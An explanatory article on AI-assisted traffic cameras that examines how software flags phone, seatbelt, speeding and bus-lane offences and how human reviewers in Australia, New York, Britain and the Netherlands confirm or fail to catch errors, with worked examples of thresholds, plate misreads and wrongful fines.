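# Traffic Cameras with Human Confirmation: Accuracy, Accountability and Officer Oversight

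## The steps from camera to fine

A traffic camera with human confirmation is a roadside enforcement system in which software picks out vehicles whose drivers may have broken a traffic law, and a person checks the evidence before an authority issues a fine. Governments use these cameras to enforce laws against speeding, running red lights, misusing bus lanes, using a phone while driving and not wearing a seatbelt. A flag is the software's report of a possible offence, and a reviewer is anyone who examines a flagged case before the fine is issued. The reviewer works from an evidence file, which contains the images, any speed reading, the time and place, and the vehicle's details.

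The steps follow much the same order everywhere. A camera records a passing vehicle, and software either flags the record or discards it. In many schemes, staff of the company that runs the cameras review the flagged cases first, a stage known as contractor screening. The remaining cases go to a confirming officer, the police officer or public official with the legal power to decide whether to issue a fine. The authority then uses the number plate to find the registered owner and sends a notice, and the recipient pays, names another driver or contests the fine. At least one person therefore reviews each case before the authority issues a fine, but reviewers see only the cases that the software has flagged. The main question about such systems is to what extent reviewers correct the software's mistakes or merely approve its choices.

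### From film to image recognition

The first automatic speed and red-light cameras used film. A sensor in or beside the road triggered the shutter, and staff later collected and developed the film and read the plates by eye. New York State's speed-camera statute, as reproduced by LegalFix, still covers older media such as microphotographs and videotape. Digital cameras replaced film, but a sensor still selected the vehicle. Radar and road sensors cannot detect a phone in a hand, so phone and seatbelt cameras photograph every vehicle, and software selects vehicles from the pictures.

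New South Wales became the first jurisdiction in the world to issue fines this way in March 2020, after a trial in 2019 and a three-month warning period, according to CarAdvice's *Queensland mobile phone and seatbelt detection cameras start today*. Queensland deployed its system in July 2021 with cameras from Acusensus, iTnews reported in *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. Victoria began with advisory letters in March 2023 and moved to fines that July. Western Australia has fined drivers for phone, seatbelt and speeding offences since 8 October 2025. The Government of Western Australia's page *Safety cameras* lists eight trailers and a growing set of fixed cameras on Perth's freeways, the latest in operation from June 2026.

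New York City's transport department, NYC DOT, reports in *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program* (2024) that the city runs the largest speed-camera program in the United States, in 750 school zones, and that state law now allows red-light cameras at 600 intersections, up from 150. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's buses, also mounts cameras on buses, and had them on 76 routes in October 2026, according to its page *Automated Camera Enforcement*.

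### Victoria's phone and seatbelt cameras

*Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), a report by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office to the state parliament, traces the Victorian procedure from start to finish. The Department of Justice and Community Safety is responsible for the program and outsources its operation to Jenoptik Australia. Victoria Police proposes the camera sites and draws up a monthly roster. Jenoptik positions the camera trailers, manages the software and carries out the first rounds of review, partly through a subcontractor.

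Each trailer carries two cameras and an infrared flash, so it can work at night and in any weather. The Victorian Government's page *Distracted driver and seatbelt detection cameras* describes two views of the cabin, one from the front and one from above. The view from above helps show whether a device is resting on the driver's body. Before enforcement starts, a trained operator checks that the trailer is within the site's boundaries and that the cameras are correctly aligned and configured.

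The software then scans the image of every vehicle and applies built-in rules to decide whether an offence appears to have taken place. Of every 1,000 vehicles photographed, it sends 147 on to people and rejects the rest. State regulations require the operators to delete rejected images within 24 hours.

Next, the contractor, Jenoptik, screens the flagged images in several stages. One employee checks each image and discards those without an offence. A team leader then checks the session, meaning one camera's deployment at one place and time. If the trailer stood in the wrong location, for example, the session is invalid and its images go no further. Two employees then examine each remaining image independently of each other, though the software and a colleague have already passed it. If they disagree, a team leader decides.

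A dark rectangle in a driver's hand may be a phone or something else, and Jenoptik gave the auditors a photograph of a wallet to illustrate the problem. Staff who cannot tell may reject such a "low-confidence" image. If the two employees are both unsure, or the team leader is, Jenoptik sends the image to the police. The procedure thus leaves the contractor some discretion over whether a doubtful image is deleted or sent to the police. The police and Jenoptik meet to look for trends in the images that Jenoptik has sent, and Jenoptik revises its verification procedures in light of police decisions on the unclear ones.

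Jenoptik has ten business days to send a verified image to Victoria Police, which makes the final decision. Police must be "satisfied an offence has occurred", according to the Victorian Government's *Road safety camera testing, certification and maintenance*. The same team decides on fines from the state's other road safety cameras, and staff who are unsure about an image can ask a supervisor. If a driver contests the fine in court, Victoria Police bears the cost and risk of the proceedings. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office regards this as an incentive to decide accurately. The auditors concluded that the review process works as intended and reduces the risk of incorrect fines, but they criticised the department for keeping some images too long and not verifying some of Jenoptik's performance data.

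Once the police have decided, the notice goes to the name and address on the plate's registration record. The fine comes with an image of the plate and the two views of the cabin, which the recipient can inspect online. In December 2025 the penalty was A$611 and four demerit points for using a phone, and A$407 and three points for a seatbelt offence, according to the city guide Concrete Playground. A driver who accumulates too many demerit points can lose their licence.

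### Who the confirming officer is

Governments tend to say that an officer confirms each offence these systems detect. According to the Queensland Government's page *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*, an authorised officer at the Queensland Revenue Office, part of the state treasury, reviews the image of a suspected offence. The page omits an earlier human review at the camera vendor, which the Queensland Audit Office describes in *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

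Victoria's public page has a similar gap. It refers to "qualified independent officers" who verify the images before the police see them, but the audit lists only Jenoptik's staff at that stage. Motorists who read only the public pages would not learn that a contractor's employees see the cabin images first, or that in Victoria those employees reject most of what the software flags. Western Australia promises review by at least two "independent human adjudicators" but does not name their employer.

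In New York, transport officials make the decision. A trained NYC DOT technician checks each speed-camera case, rejects any that bad weather or other interference makes impossible to verify, and issues a notice of liability. Under state law, a sworn certificate from a city technician who has inspected the images is prima facie evidence, so the facts in it stand unless the owner rebuts them. For bus lanes, the MTA sends NYC DOT the video from its cameras with the plate, location and time, and says that city employees review this material.

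### What the reviewer has to decide

The reviewer's task also changes with the offence. A speeding case depends on a measurement. New York's cameras use the same radar and laser technology as the police, and record a vehicle only if it exceeds the limit by more than ten miles per hour. A reviewer can check that the plate is legible and that the picture shows one plausible vehicle, but has to rely largely on the instrument for the speed itself, so most of the safeguards are in the equipment. Fixed cameras in Victoria measure each speed twice, with two independent units, and two reviewers must then agree, according to the Victorian Government's *Speed verification*. New York law requires a daily self-test and an annual calibration check by an independent laboratory, according to *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1180-B* at Public.Law.

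To confirm a red-light offence, the reviewer has to see where the vehicle was while the signal was red. Bus-lane offences are harder to confirm because the law lets other vehicles use the lanes for some purposes. In New York a driver may enter a bus lane to make the next right turn, to reach the kerb or a driveway within 200 feet, to pick up or drop off passengers quickly, or to get out of the way of an emergency vehicle. A single photograph cannot distinguish these uses from an offence, so the system described in the City of New York's *New York City Bus Lane Camera Enforcement* uses recorded video and trained operators. For vehicles standing in a bus lane or at a bus stop, the MTA also requires two buses to observe the vehicle, more than five minutes apart in a lane and more than two and a half minutes apart at a stop.

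Phone and seatbelt offences are judged from the picture alone, without a speed reading or a traffic signal to consult. The reviewer must first decide what an object is and then whether the legal definition covers it. Victoria's rules on portable devices extend to tablets, cameras and video game consoles, but exclude two-way radios and anything mounted or worn. In Western Australia, a phone resting on the driver's lap is an offence even if the driver never touches it and the car is stopped at a red light. Wearing a buckled seatbelt under the arm is also an offence there. Human review could add most in these cases, because the reviewer judges the same evidence the machine used and can reach a different conclusion. A single camera in Western Australia can detect speeding, phone use and seatbelt offences at once.

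### False flags, missed offences and the threshold

Such software can make two kinds of error. A false flag, or false positive, is a flag on a vehicle whose driver committed no offence, like the driver with the wallet. A false negative is a real offence that the software misses. The balance between them depends on the decision threshold, which sets how strong the signs of an offence must be before the software raises a flag.

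Suppose 1,000 cars pass a camera and ten of the drivers are holding a phone. The software scores each image from 0 to 100 for how strongly it suggests a phone. With the threshold at 50, it flags 60 drivers, including nine of the ten phone users. With the threshold at 80, it flags 12 drivers, including six phone users. Raising the threshold cuts false flags from 51 to six but increases missed offences from one to four.

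Human reviewers can reject false flags, but they cannot recover missed offences, because the system deletes the images it has not flagged. An agency with enough reviewers can therefore set the threshold low and have them remove the extra false flags, though this takes more labour. The Queensland Audit Office sees a similar advantage in the large number of reviews at the vendor, since people can check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy is still improving. The arrangement protects drivers only if the reviewers reject the false flags. A false flag that gets past all of them results in a wrongful fine, a term that also covers a fine sent to the owner of the wrong vehicle.

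A threshold can also be a deliberate legal allowance. In New York, a driver doing 34 miles per hour in a 25 zone has broken the limit, but not by enough to trigger the camera.

### Owner or driver, civil or criminal

Reviewers confirm that an offence took place in a particular vehicle, but not who was driving. Victoria states that its cameras do not use facial recognition. The law deals with the unidentified driver in one of two ways.

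Under owner liability, the registered owner pays, whoever was driving. New York's speed cameras do not photograph the driver, and the $50 notice goes to the owner. The owner is responsible if the car was being used with their express or implied permission. The City of New York's *School zone speed camera violations* lists an unrecovered stolen car among the possible defences.

Under driver liability, the penalty belongs to the person who drove, and the registration record is only a starting point for identifying them. Victoria treats many camera offences, including speeding and disobeying signals, as "operator onus" offences, which means that an owner who does not nominate another driver becomes liable and is deemed to have committed the offence, according to *Nominate another driver* by the legal service Justice Connect. New South Wales has a similar rule. Revenue NSW's *Fail to nominate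 fine factsheet* (2026) says that owners who do not know who was driving can view the camera image, but warns that the driver may not be visible in it.

The nomination matters because demerit points go to the driver. When Fines Victoria, the state's fines agency, accepts a nomination, it withdraws the original fine and reissues it to the person named, who can reject the nomination. A false nomination can cost more than A$10,000. Companies have no licence to lose, so for some offences they receive a fine of over A$3,000, which is reduced to the individual rate once they name the driver.

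The two forms of liability carry different kinds of penalty. New York's camera fines are civil. They don't add licence points, affect insurance or involve the criminal justice system. A speeding notice costs $50 at any speed, though the MTA's bus-lane fines rise to $250 for repeat violations. If a police officer stops the driver instead, a first speeding offence costs $90 to $600 plus an $88 state surcharge, and adds at least four points to the licence. Victorian fines are closer to criminal law, since the notice alleges an offence, adds points to the driver's licence and can lead to court. The difference is clearest at high speed. In Victoria, if a camera records a car at 25 km/h or more above the limit, or at 130 km/h or more, the owner has 28 days to name the driver if it was someone else. After that, the state records the offence as a conviction against the owner and suspends the owner's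 licence.

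## How the software selects vehicles and where it errs

To support a fine, the system has to establish that an offence took place, which vehicle was involved and whose number plate it carried. It can get two of these right and the third wrong. Engineers can test a speed-measuring instrument against a more accurate one, whereas the errors of software that detects phone and seatbelt offences depend on what is in the picture.

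### Radar and average speed

A roadside radar transmits microwaves at a fixed frequency and compares them with the echo from a passing vehicle. The vehicle's movement shifts the frequency of the echo (the Doppler effect). The shift is 2fv cos θ / c, where f is the transmitted frequency, v the vehicle's speed, θ the angle between the beam and the direction of travel, and c the speed of light. British devices transmit at about 24.1 gigahertz, so a car moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) through a beam set at 20 degrees shifts the echo by about 3,020 hertz.

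The device calculates speed from the frequency shift, so it has to assume an angle. If the true angle is 18 degrees and the device assumes 20, the reading comes out 1.2% too high. The *Speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* (2022), published by Great Britain's Home Office, requires the maker of a radar that looks across the road to set the angle between 15 and 25 degrees, mark it on the antenna, and fix the camera so that nobody can re-aim it without disabling the measurement. The permitted drift in the transmitted frequency, 25 megahertz either way, changes the reading by only 0.1%.

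Average-speed systems measure speed without radar, using a camera at each end of a stretch of road. Each camera reads the plate of every passing vehicle and records the time by satellite clock. A central computer looks for two records with identical plate readings and divides the distance between the cameras by the time between the records. A car that covers 1,000 metres in 45 seconds has averaged 80 km/h. If the result is below the enforcement threshold, the system deletes both records.

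The distance between the two cameras has to be right, and the British rules for measuring it favour the driver. Surveyors measure the shortest path a vehicle could take, along the inside of each bend, three times. If the measurements agree to within 1%, the shortest one counts. The cameras must also stand where only one route connects them.

If the software misreads a plate at one of the two cameras, the records usually fail to match and a speeding driver escapes. The software can also wrongly flag a vehicle when two vehicles carry the same plate number. If one passes the first camera and the other passes the second shortly afterwards, the software treats them as a single fast car. The evidence file must include pictures from both cameras showing the plate and the surrounding part of the vehicle, so a reviewer who compares them may notice that the vehicles are different.

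### The check by two photographs

British rules require every automatic speed camera to measure a vehicle's speed a second time by an independent method. The Gatso, a fixed camera that photographs vehicles from behind, uses the best-known method. If its radar reading exceeds a set threshold, the camera takes two pictures, and white lines painted on the road show how far the vehicle moved between them, according to What Car?'s *Every type of speed camera in the UK revealed*.

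If the two frames are 0.5 seconds apart and the lines show that the car travelled 10 metres, its speed was 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The authority must reject the case if this figure differs from the radar reading by more than 10%. With a radar reading of 72 km/h, the photographs must therefore show between 9 and 11 metres of travel. The lines need no standard spacing. The Home Office (2011) told a member of the public that any marks a known distance apart would do.

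This lets the reviewer check the speed itself instead of relying on the instrument, but the check is coarse. If a car is doing 50 km/h and the radar reads 54, the difference is about 7% and the case passes. The photographs can expose only gross errors, such as an echo from a different car. *Wie verlässlich ist der nachträgliche Schätzwert („Plausibilisierung“) bei der amtlichen Geschwindigkeitsüberwachung?* (2018), from Germany's national metrology institute (PTB), examines the reverse situation, in which someone uses an estimate made afterwards to dispute a calibrated reading, and considers how reliable such an estimate is.

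A second measurement is a weaker check the more it shares with the first. The British handbook originally required full electronic, electrical and physical isolation between the two. The Home Office's *Amendments to the speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* (2024) relaxed this to isolation "insofar as practical and practicable". The weakness is more obvious in average-speed systems, where the second calculation uses a separate clock but takes the distance from the same surveyed table. If the table recorded a 1,000-metre stretch as 1,100 metres, both speeds would be 10% too high, but they would still agree and the pictures would not reveal the mistake.

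An accurate reading can also lead to a wrongful fine if the camera applies the wrong limit, as happened with variable speed limits in England.

### Several vehicles in view

After the radar measures a speed, the system has to work out which vehicle in the photograph was travelling at that speed. This is easy on an empty road, but in traffic the radar echo may come from a fast car in the far lane while a slower one fills the middle of the picture.

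A narrow beam reduces the risk. The British limit for an across-the-road radar is five degrees, which makes the beam about 1.7 metres wide at a distance of 20 metres. Some energy leaks out at other angles in side lobes, whose strength must be no more than about a thirtieth of the main beam's. To test a radar mounted above the road, engineers place it over the middle lane of a motorway and let at least 500 vehicles pass in each lane. It must not detect any in the neighbouring lanes. Even a radar that passes this demanding test may make errors. By a statistical rule of thumb, if n trials produce no error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. If a thousand vehicles pass in the two neighbouring lanes and none is detected, the rate could therefore be as high as three per thousand.

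Newer tracking radars follow the position and speed of many vehicles at once, which should make it easier to attribute a speed to the right vehicle. The Home Office had not yet fully developed its requirements for these radars when it issued its handbook. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) drafts model requirements for measuring instruments. Its *Traffic speed meters* (2025) replaced a 1990 text that dealt only with radar, and lists "certainty of vehicle identification" as a separate requirement.

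The two photographs, taken half a second apart, can also help the reviewer detect when a speed reading has been matched to the wrong car. For example, the radar might measure a car at 90 km/h while the picture centres on a slower car beside it. A car at 90 km/h covers 12.5 metres in half a second. If the pictured car moved only 10 metres, its speed was 72 km/h, a fifth below the reading, and the reviewer has to reject the case.

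Red-light cameras measure less than speed cameras but have to attribute an offence in the same way. In Britain, the system must detect the amber light, then the red light, then a vehicle over the stop line before it can take a picture. One image has to show the vehicle straddling the line, and another should show it far enough into the junction to make clear that the driver meant to continue. A reviewer can compare these images with the positions of nearby vehicles, whereas a single photograph cannot show a vehicle's speed.

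### Calibration and type approval

Type approval and calibration support the reliability of a speed reading. Type approval is official certification that the police may use a particular model of measuring device for enforcement. Calibration is the periodic comparison of an individual device with a reference of known accuracy.

For type approval in Great Britain, an independent laboratory tests the model at the manufacturer's expense. On a road or track, engineers drive a car with its own accurate speed instrument past the device at least 500 times for each configuration and direction. The device may read up to 2 mph too high, or 3% at speeds above 66 mph. It may read up to 5 mph too low, or 10% at speeds above 50 mph. At a true speed of 50 mph, any reading from 45 to 52 is acceptable. The limit is deliberately stricter for high readings because they can lead to a driver being wrongly fined,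 whereas a low reading means the authority loses a case.

Approval also makes a device's record admissible in court, provided that the police have met any conditions attached to the approval, according to the Home Office's *Submission process guidance*. The handbook adds that approved automatic systems need no corroborating evidence. The road safety charity RoSPA, in *Compliance and the law Type approval*, describes the approval process as rigorous and as an assurance that the device and its data are accurate.

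Each device then needs calibration every year. Sensys Gatso's *Certificate of Calibration* (2026), which Lincolnshire Police has published, covers one radar camera from May 2026 to May 2027. The camera's readings matched the reference at five speeds between 18 and 149 mph, against a tolerance of 1 mph either way. Its two photographs were 500 milliseconds apart, with a tolerance of five milliseconds. An error of that size would change the 72 km/h in the example above by about 0.7 km/h. The manufacturer did the calibration itself, as the rules allow.

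A German case shows the limits of both procedures. The Leivtec XV3, a speed camera first approved in 2009, passed its official tests, but in 2021 a group of independent experts compared it with other instruments, using specially prepared vehicles, and found errors beyond the permitted limits. PTB, which had approved the device, then ran its own trials with reflectors inside the test cars. Its *Zwischenstand im Zusammenhang mit mutmaßlichen Messwertabweichungen beim Geschwindigkeitsüberwachungsgerät Leivtec XV3* (2021) also records excessive errors, all in the driver's favour. PTB's *Abschlussstand im Zusammenhang mit unzulässigen Messwertabweichungen beim Geschwindigkeitsüberwachungsgerät Leivtec XV3* (2021) confirmed cases of excessive error after a long series of tests. *Pace measurements still not correct*, published by the trade site Autohub, reported a further PTB statement that the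 experts had also recorded errors against drivers, even after the manufacturer revised the operating instructions. The case shows that an approved model can have a fault that the approval tests missed, but tests on prepared cars cannot establish how many drivers in ordinary traffic were wrongly fined.

The British handbook covers cameras for speed, traffic lights and closed motorway lanes. It expressly excludes bus-lane cameras, and its tests do not cover phones or seatbelts.

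### Reading the plate

To read a number plate, the software finds the plate in the image, corrects the angle and contrast, recognises each character and checks that the result fits a valid format. It can mistake lettering on a van or a T-shirt for a plate, but more often it misreads the characters.

A small error rate per character produces a much larger error rate per plate. If the software recognises each character correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of reading a seven-character plate correctly is 0.99⁷, or about 93%. At 98% accuracy per character, the chance falls to about 87%, and at 95% it falls to about 70%. On a road with 100,000 vehicles a day, software with 99% accuracy per character would misread nearly 7,000 plates daily.

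The assumption of independence is a simplification, because mud, glare or motion blur tends to spoil several characters on the same plate. The errors therefore fall on fewer vehicles, and the share of perfect readings may be higher than 93%. Many misreadings are harmless because the result breaks the format rules or matches no registered vehicle. The dangerous ones turn one valid number into another. For example, if the software reads an 8 as a 3, the notice may go to the wrong person.

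Charran R and Dubey (2026), in *Edge-AI Perception Node for Cooperative Road-Safety Enforcement and Connected-Vehicle Integration*, tested a small roadside computer on Indian traffic and reported that it read 79 of 93 plates correctly, or 84.9%. Indian plates have up to ten characters, so on the simple model above this corresponds to about 98.4% accuracy per character. In their breakdown of the three live videos, however, only 15 of 19 readings were correct, or 79%. Non-standard regional plates accounted for about 70% of the reading errors.

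*Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (Li, Malagavalli and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results with freely available software. The program read the full plate in 46% of 1,800 images from a Brazilian test collection. This is weak evidence about how a fixed enforcement camera with its own lens and flash would perform, but it shows how much plate reading depends on the equipment and the images.

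Cloned plates cause errors even when the software reads every character correctly. If a speeding driver has copied another car's number, the fine goes to that car's owner. The remedy is to compare the vehicle in the picture with the make and colour on the registration record. Li and colleagues point out that a driver can easily change a plate to avoid enforcement, but that changing the colour is harder and changing the make and model harder still. The same comparison catches many ordinary misreadings, since a number that is wrong by one character will usually belong to a different kind of car.

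Software may do this comparison poorly. In daytime recordings from Austin, Texas, mostly made with hand-held phones, Li and colleagues' program identified the colour correctly in 60.8% of cases, the make in 48.6%, and both make and model in 16.9%. An automatic check of make and model with that accuracy would wrongly flag about five out of six honest drivers. A reviewer who compares the photograph with the record can probably do better, if the evidence file contains the record and the reviewer has time to read it. Neither the software nor the reviewer will catch a cloner who copies the number of a car of the same model and colour.

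### Scores for phones and seatbelts

The system uses an image classifier to find a phone in a driver's hand. Engineers train this program on many pictures, each labelled to show whether the driver is holding a phone. Training adjusts the program's internal settings step by step until pictures with a held phone tend to produce high numbers and the others low ones. For a new image, a common design adds up the evidence into a single number z and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). If z is 2, the score is 0.88.

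A score of 0.88 means an 88% chance that the driver was holding a phone only if phones are as common on the road as they were in the training pictures. Suppose half of the training pictures showed a phone and the score was accurate for that mixture. A driver with a phone is then about seven times as likely to produce such an image as a driver without one. If only one driver in 100 is holding a phone, the odds start at 1 to 99, and multiplying them by seven gives about 7 to 99, or roughly a 7% chance that this driver was holding a phone.

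Raising the threshold for flagging a vehicle reduces false flags but increases missed offences, as in the earlier example of 1,000 cars. The best threshold also depends on conditions, because a dark or blurred image gives the classifier less information. A threshold that works well at noon may miss more offences or produce more false flags at night. In trials by Charran R and Dubey on other offences, which used a threshold of 0.50 for detecting objects, detection fell from 97.9% in clear daylight to 93.8% at night and 91.6% in rain or glare.

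A classifier recognizes a phone by the shapes, edges and contrasts that went with the label "phone" in training, and a wallet in a raised hand has most of them. A hand scratching the head has the same outline as a hand holding a phone to the ear. Engineers try to reduce such errors by adding training pictures that don't contain the object. *Next-Gen Traffic Surveillance* (Dede, Sarsıl and colleagues, 2023) describes a traffic-sign detector trained on 12,977 images of signs, plus 1,226 background scenes without signs to cut false positives. The method works only for things that somebody thought to include, so a program trained on many empty hands but few wallets will still tend to mistake wallets for phones.

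Seatbelts are harder in one respect, because the offence is the absence of something. Blur or shadow that hides a phone makes the software miss an offence, but if it hides a seatbelt, the software may flag a driver who is wearing one. A black belt against a black coat has almost no visible edge, and a strip of sunlight can break the line of a belt. A bag strap or a diagonal shadow can also look like a belt and conceal a real offence. For passengers, the software first has to detect whether anyone is in the seat, and an empty seat with a jacket over the backrest can look like a person without a belt. Most of these cases are easy for a reviewer with a sharp picture and a second angle, but the reviewer may also miss a black belt on a black coat because the information is missing from the image.

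### What test scores can predict

Research papers often report accuracy so high that a reviewer would seem to have little to do. Charran R and Dubey claim 97.7% detection accuracy with no false positives, and present their device as a way to issue tickets without human intervention. The device covers speeding, red-light and crossing offences, driving the wrong way and illegal U-turns, but not phone or seatbelt offences.

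The live test behind the claim used three videos, 17 minutes in total, with 225 vehicles and 19 confirmed violations other than speeding. The device found 18 of them, which is 94.7%, not 97.7%. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to nearly 100%. The device also estimated speeds from the video. Its average error in the live test was between 6.2 and 9.2 km/h, two to three times the over-reading that British type approval would allow at ordinary speeds. In prepared clips with road markings exactly 100 metres apart, the error had been about 3 km/h.

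About 206 of the vehicles had committed none of the offences being counted, and the software flagged none of them. By the rule of thumb above, that result is still compatible with a false-flag rate of up to 1.5%, or nearly 15,000 false flags per million law-abiding drivers. The plate readings are a more immediate obstacle to automatic ticketing, because with 84.9% of readings correct, about one ticket in seven would carry the wrong number.

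Even a large and careful test can understate the share of flags that are false if offences are more common in the test than on the road. For example, a classifier might find 95% of phone users and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. If a million vehicles pass and 5,000 of the drivers are using a phone, the software correctly flags 4,750 drivers and wrongly flags 9,950. About two in three flags are false, although the software has classified 99% of all vehicles correctly. A program that never flagged anybody would classify 99.5% correctly. In a test set where half of the pictures showed a phone, only about one in 100 of the same classifier's flags would be false.

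The software's errors on the road also tend to cluster, because a badly aimed camera or low winter sun can spoil hundreds of images in a row. Researchers, however, usually test in a limited range of places and weather.

Drivers can see some official evidence about the accuracy of speed cameras. For instance, the Devon and Cornwall Road Safety Team's *Device Type Approval Documents* lists the approvals for the area's speed and red-light cameras, and the certificate from Sensys Gatso gives measured results for a single device. The certificate contains no figure for readings attributed to the wrong vehicle or for misread plates.

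Assessing the accuracy of phone and seatbelt cameras would require knowing what share of innocent vehicles they flag and what share of offences they miss, in ordinary traffic and at the threshold in use. Victoria's records give a partial answer. The contractor's staff reject most of the software's flags, so a flag at that setting is weak evidence that the driver did anything wrong.

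## What reviewers do with a flagged case, and why they confirm mistakes

Reviewers sometimes confirm a mistaken flag because the picture is hard to read, but authorities have also issued fines on pictures that plainly showed no offence. The mistakes therefore also depend on what reviewers expect to see and how closely they look.

### The task at the screen

The Dutch police use a camera called MONOcam to detect drivers holding a phone. *Values? Camera? Action!* (2024) shows what officers do with flagged cases in an ordinary shift. For the study, an ethnographer spent more than 120 hours between November 2021 and September 2022 with ten of the eleven police teams that operate the camera.

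An officer sets up the camera on a motorway overpass and connects it by cable to a laptop in a police van. Five image-recognition models find and read the number plate, find the windscreen and look for a phone in the driver's hand. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the software looks for hands, mobile devices and phone holders, and flags a case when it detects a hand with a device that is not in a holder. The laptop adds each flagged case to a list and deletes the rest.

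When the officer clicks on a case, the evidence file shows a photograph of the driver, a photograph of the plate and the software's reading of the plate number. The officer has to decide whether the picture shows an offence and whether the software has read the plate correctly. If there is no offence, the officer clicks "no hit" and the laptop deletes the photographs. The officer can work through the list at any point in the shift but has to judge every case before closing the software.

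The accepted cases then go to DigiBon, the program in which the police write their reports. The first officer assigns each case to a colleague, which takes at least seven mouse clicks per case. The colleague checks every case again and rejects any that don't meet their own standard. Sometimes the two discuss a photograph until they agree. The first officer turns the cases both accepted into police reports, and a separate government agency collects the fines. DigiBon generates most of each report, though the officer can change the text. The officer's formal statement that an offence took place is therefore largely standard wording, much like the certificate a New York technician signs.

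Official descriptions of this check differ. The Algorithm Register mentions only "an employee" who reviews possible violations on the laptop. Two officers must always check the photograph independently, according to *How the Dutch police aim to use algorithms responsibly*, Utrecht University's profile of Isabelle Donatz-Fest, who observed MONOcam for her doctorate. The ethnography confirms that there are two officers, but they are not fully independent. The second officer sees only the cases that the first has accepted, and so knows that the software flagged an offence and a colleague agreed. The second officer can stop a wrongful fine but cannot restore a case that the first wrongly rejected.

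The setting does not encourage close attention. Most officers sit alone in the van for hours without a chance to use a toilet. Some catch up on paperwork or watch films and go through the list now and then. Others amuse themselves by watching drivers on the screen sing, dance, pick their noses or raise a middle finger at the camera. The ethnographer found the work boring and repetitive, and thought such entertainment might help officers stay alert.

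Time per case matters because the software can send reviewers so many images. At the rate Victoria's software flags vehicles, a road with 100,000 vehicles a day would produce 14,700 images. Checking each one once would take about 20 hours at five seconds per image, and more than 120 hours at 30 seconds. An agency with a limited staff has a strong reason to want quick decisions. Five seconds may be enough to see that both of a driver's hands are on the wheel, but it is hardly enough to enlarge a dark rectangle, check the second camera's view and compare the plate with the software's reading.

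### How much doubt is enough to reject

Before the Dutch police introduced MONOcam, its designers met the public prosecution service to agree on what a photograph has to show. The resulting criteria, set out in a manual built into the software, include how many sections of the driver's fingers should be visible and advice to look for a logo on the back of the phone. They still left officers a good deal of room for judgement.

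Almost every officer in *Values? Camera? Action!* repeated some version of the motto "when in doubt, throw it out", but they differed on what counted as doubt. Some were very strict, while others accepted photographs in which the supposed phone might have been a pen. In one case a hand was visible but the phone was hard to see. An experienced officer called it an offence because of the driver's posture and where he was looking. A newer colleague objected that not even a full finger was showing, and the experienced officer gave way and deleted the photograph.

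The disagreement is about what kind of evidence a reviewer may use. Posture and gaze are good clues that a driver is on the phone, but they do not show a phone. The driver's posture is also likely to have triggered the software, so a reviewer who relies on it too adds little to the software's judgment.

Training did not remove these differences. Only one "ambassador" in each team had formal training, and the ambassadors taught everyone else. At least two teams appointed new ambassadors during the fieldwork, and nobody organised training for them. Some officers used the camera almost daily in spring and summer, while others used it a few days a month and had more trouble remembering the details. The police later changed the system and gave officers extra instruction in response to the research.

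Officers also used the second check to settle doubtful cases. Some forwarded an ambiguous photograph just to discuss it with a colleague, and some teams marked photographs without an offence as hits to use them for teaching. This helped the teams agree on a standard, and the innocent drivers were not fined. But it also meant that the first officer did not always think the driver was guilty when accepting a photograph, so a second officer who assumed this would have been mistaken. Victoria has a more formal process, in which the contractor's staff can pass doubtful images to the police.

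Poor pictures account for many other rejections. MONOcam photographs reflective windscreens at high speed, and sunlight from the wrong direction causes glare or leaves the driver in shadow. In weak light the image is grainy. In rain the software sometimes flagged windscreen wipers as phones, which gave officers extra work. The coated windscreens on some expensive cars came out blue, purple or orange, and officers often had to let drivers go even when they thought the drivers were probably using a phone. Strict reviewers therefore reject real offences along with false flags, and some of the drivers who benefit are those with coated windscreens.

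### Mistakes that were visible in the picture

In November 2023 Tim Hanssen, a Dutch IT specialist, received a fine of €380, plus €9 in costs, for holding a phone while driving on the A2 motorway the month before. He said he had only been scratching his head. The AI Incident Database lists ten reports of the case under *Incident 860*. According to an Oddity Central article reproduced there, Hanssen seems at first glance to be on the phone in the photograph, but a closer look shows that there is nothing in his hand.

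The Dutch procedure requires two officers to check such a photograph. If they followed it in Hanssen's case, both accepted a picture of an empty hand. This conclusion is based on the general rule and Hanssen's own account, because the reports do not include a police record of how the officers handled his case.

The motto about doubt should have protected him, but it works only if the reviewer has doubts. A hand raised beside an ear looks like a phone call, and the officer already expects one because the case was flagged. To see that the driver is innocent, the officer has to notice that there is no phone, which is harder than noticing one. An officer could also reason that the hand was hiding the phone. The Dutch rule on visible finger sections does not settle this, because fingers are just as visible on an empty hand.

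A Dutch driver in 's-Hertogenbosch says she had a similar experience in July 2025. She had just had a wisdom tooth removed and was holding an ice pack to her face, according to PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025). This time the driver was holding something, so a reviewer had to identify the object as well as notice it.

The British case needed no such judgement. In 2021 David and Paula Knight, who live in Surrey, received a £60 penalty notice for driving in a bus lane in Bath, a city they had not visited that day. The enclosed photographs showed a woman walking along the bus lane in a T-shirt that read "KNITTER". The plate on the Knights' van is KN19 TER. According to ITV News' *Couple fined for driving in Bath bus lane* (2021), Mr Knight thought the letter was a joke by friends until the council demanded payment. The council withdrew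 the notice once it learned of the mistake. The Independent's *Couple fined after bus lane camera photographs text on woman’s top* gives the fine as £90, possibly because British councils can add half to an unpaid penalty.

The software evidently read the I in "KNITTER" as a 1 and the first T as a 9, which produced a valid number belonging to a real vehicle. A current British plate has two letters, two digits and three more letters, so a format check should have ruled out "KNITTER", which has letters in the third and fourth positions. The check may even have contributed to the mistake, if the program required digits in those positions and substituted the ones that looked most similar.

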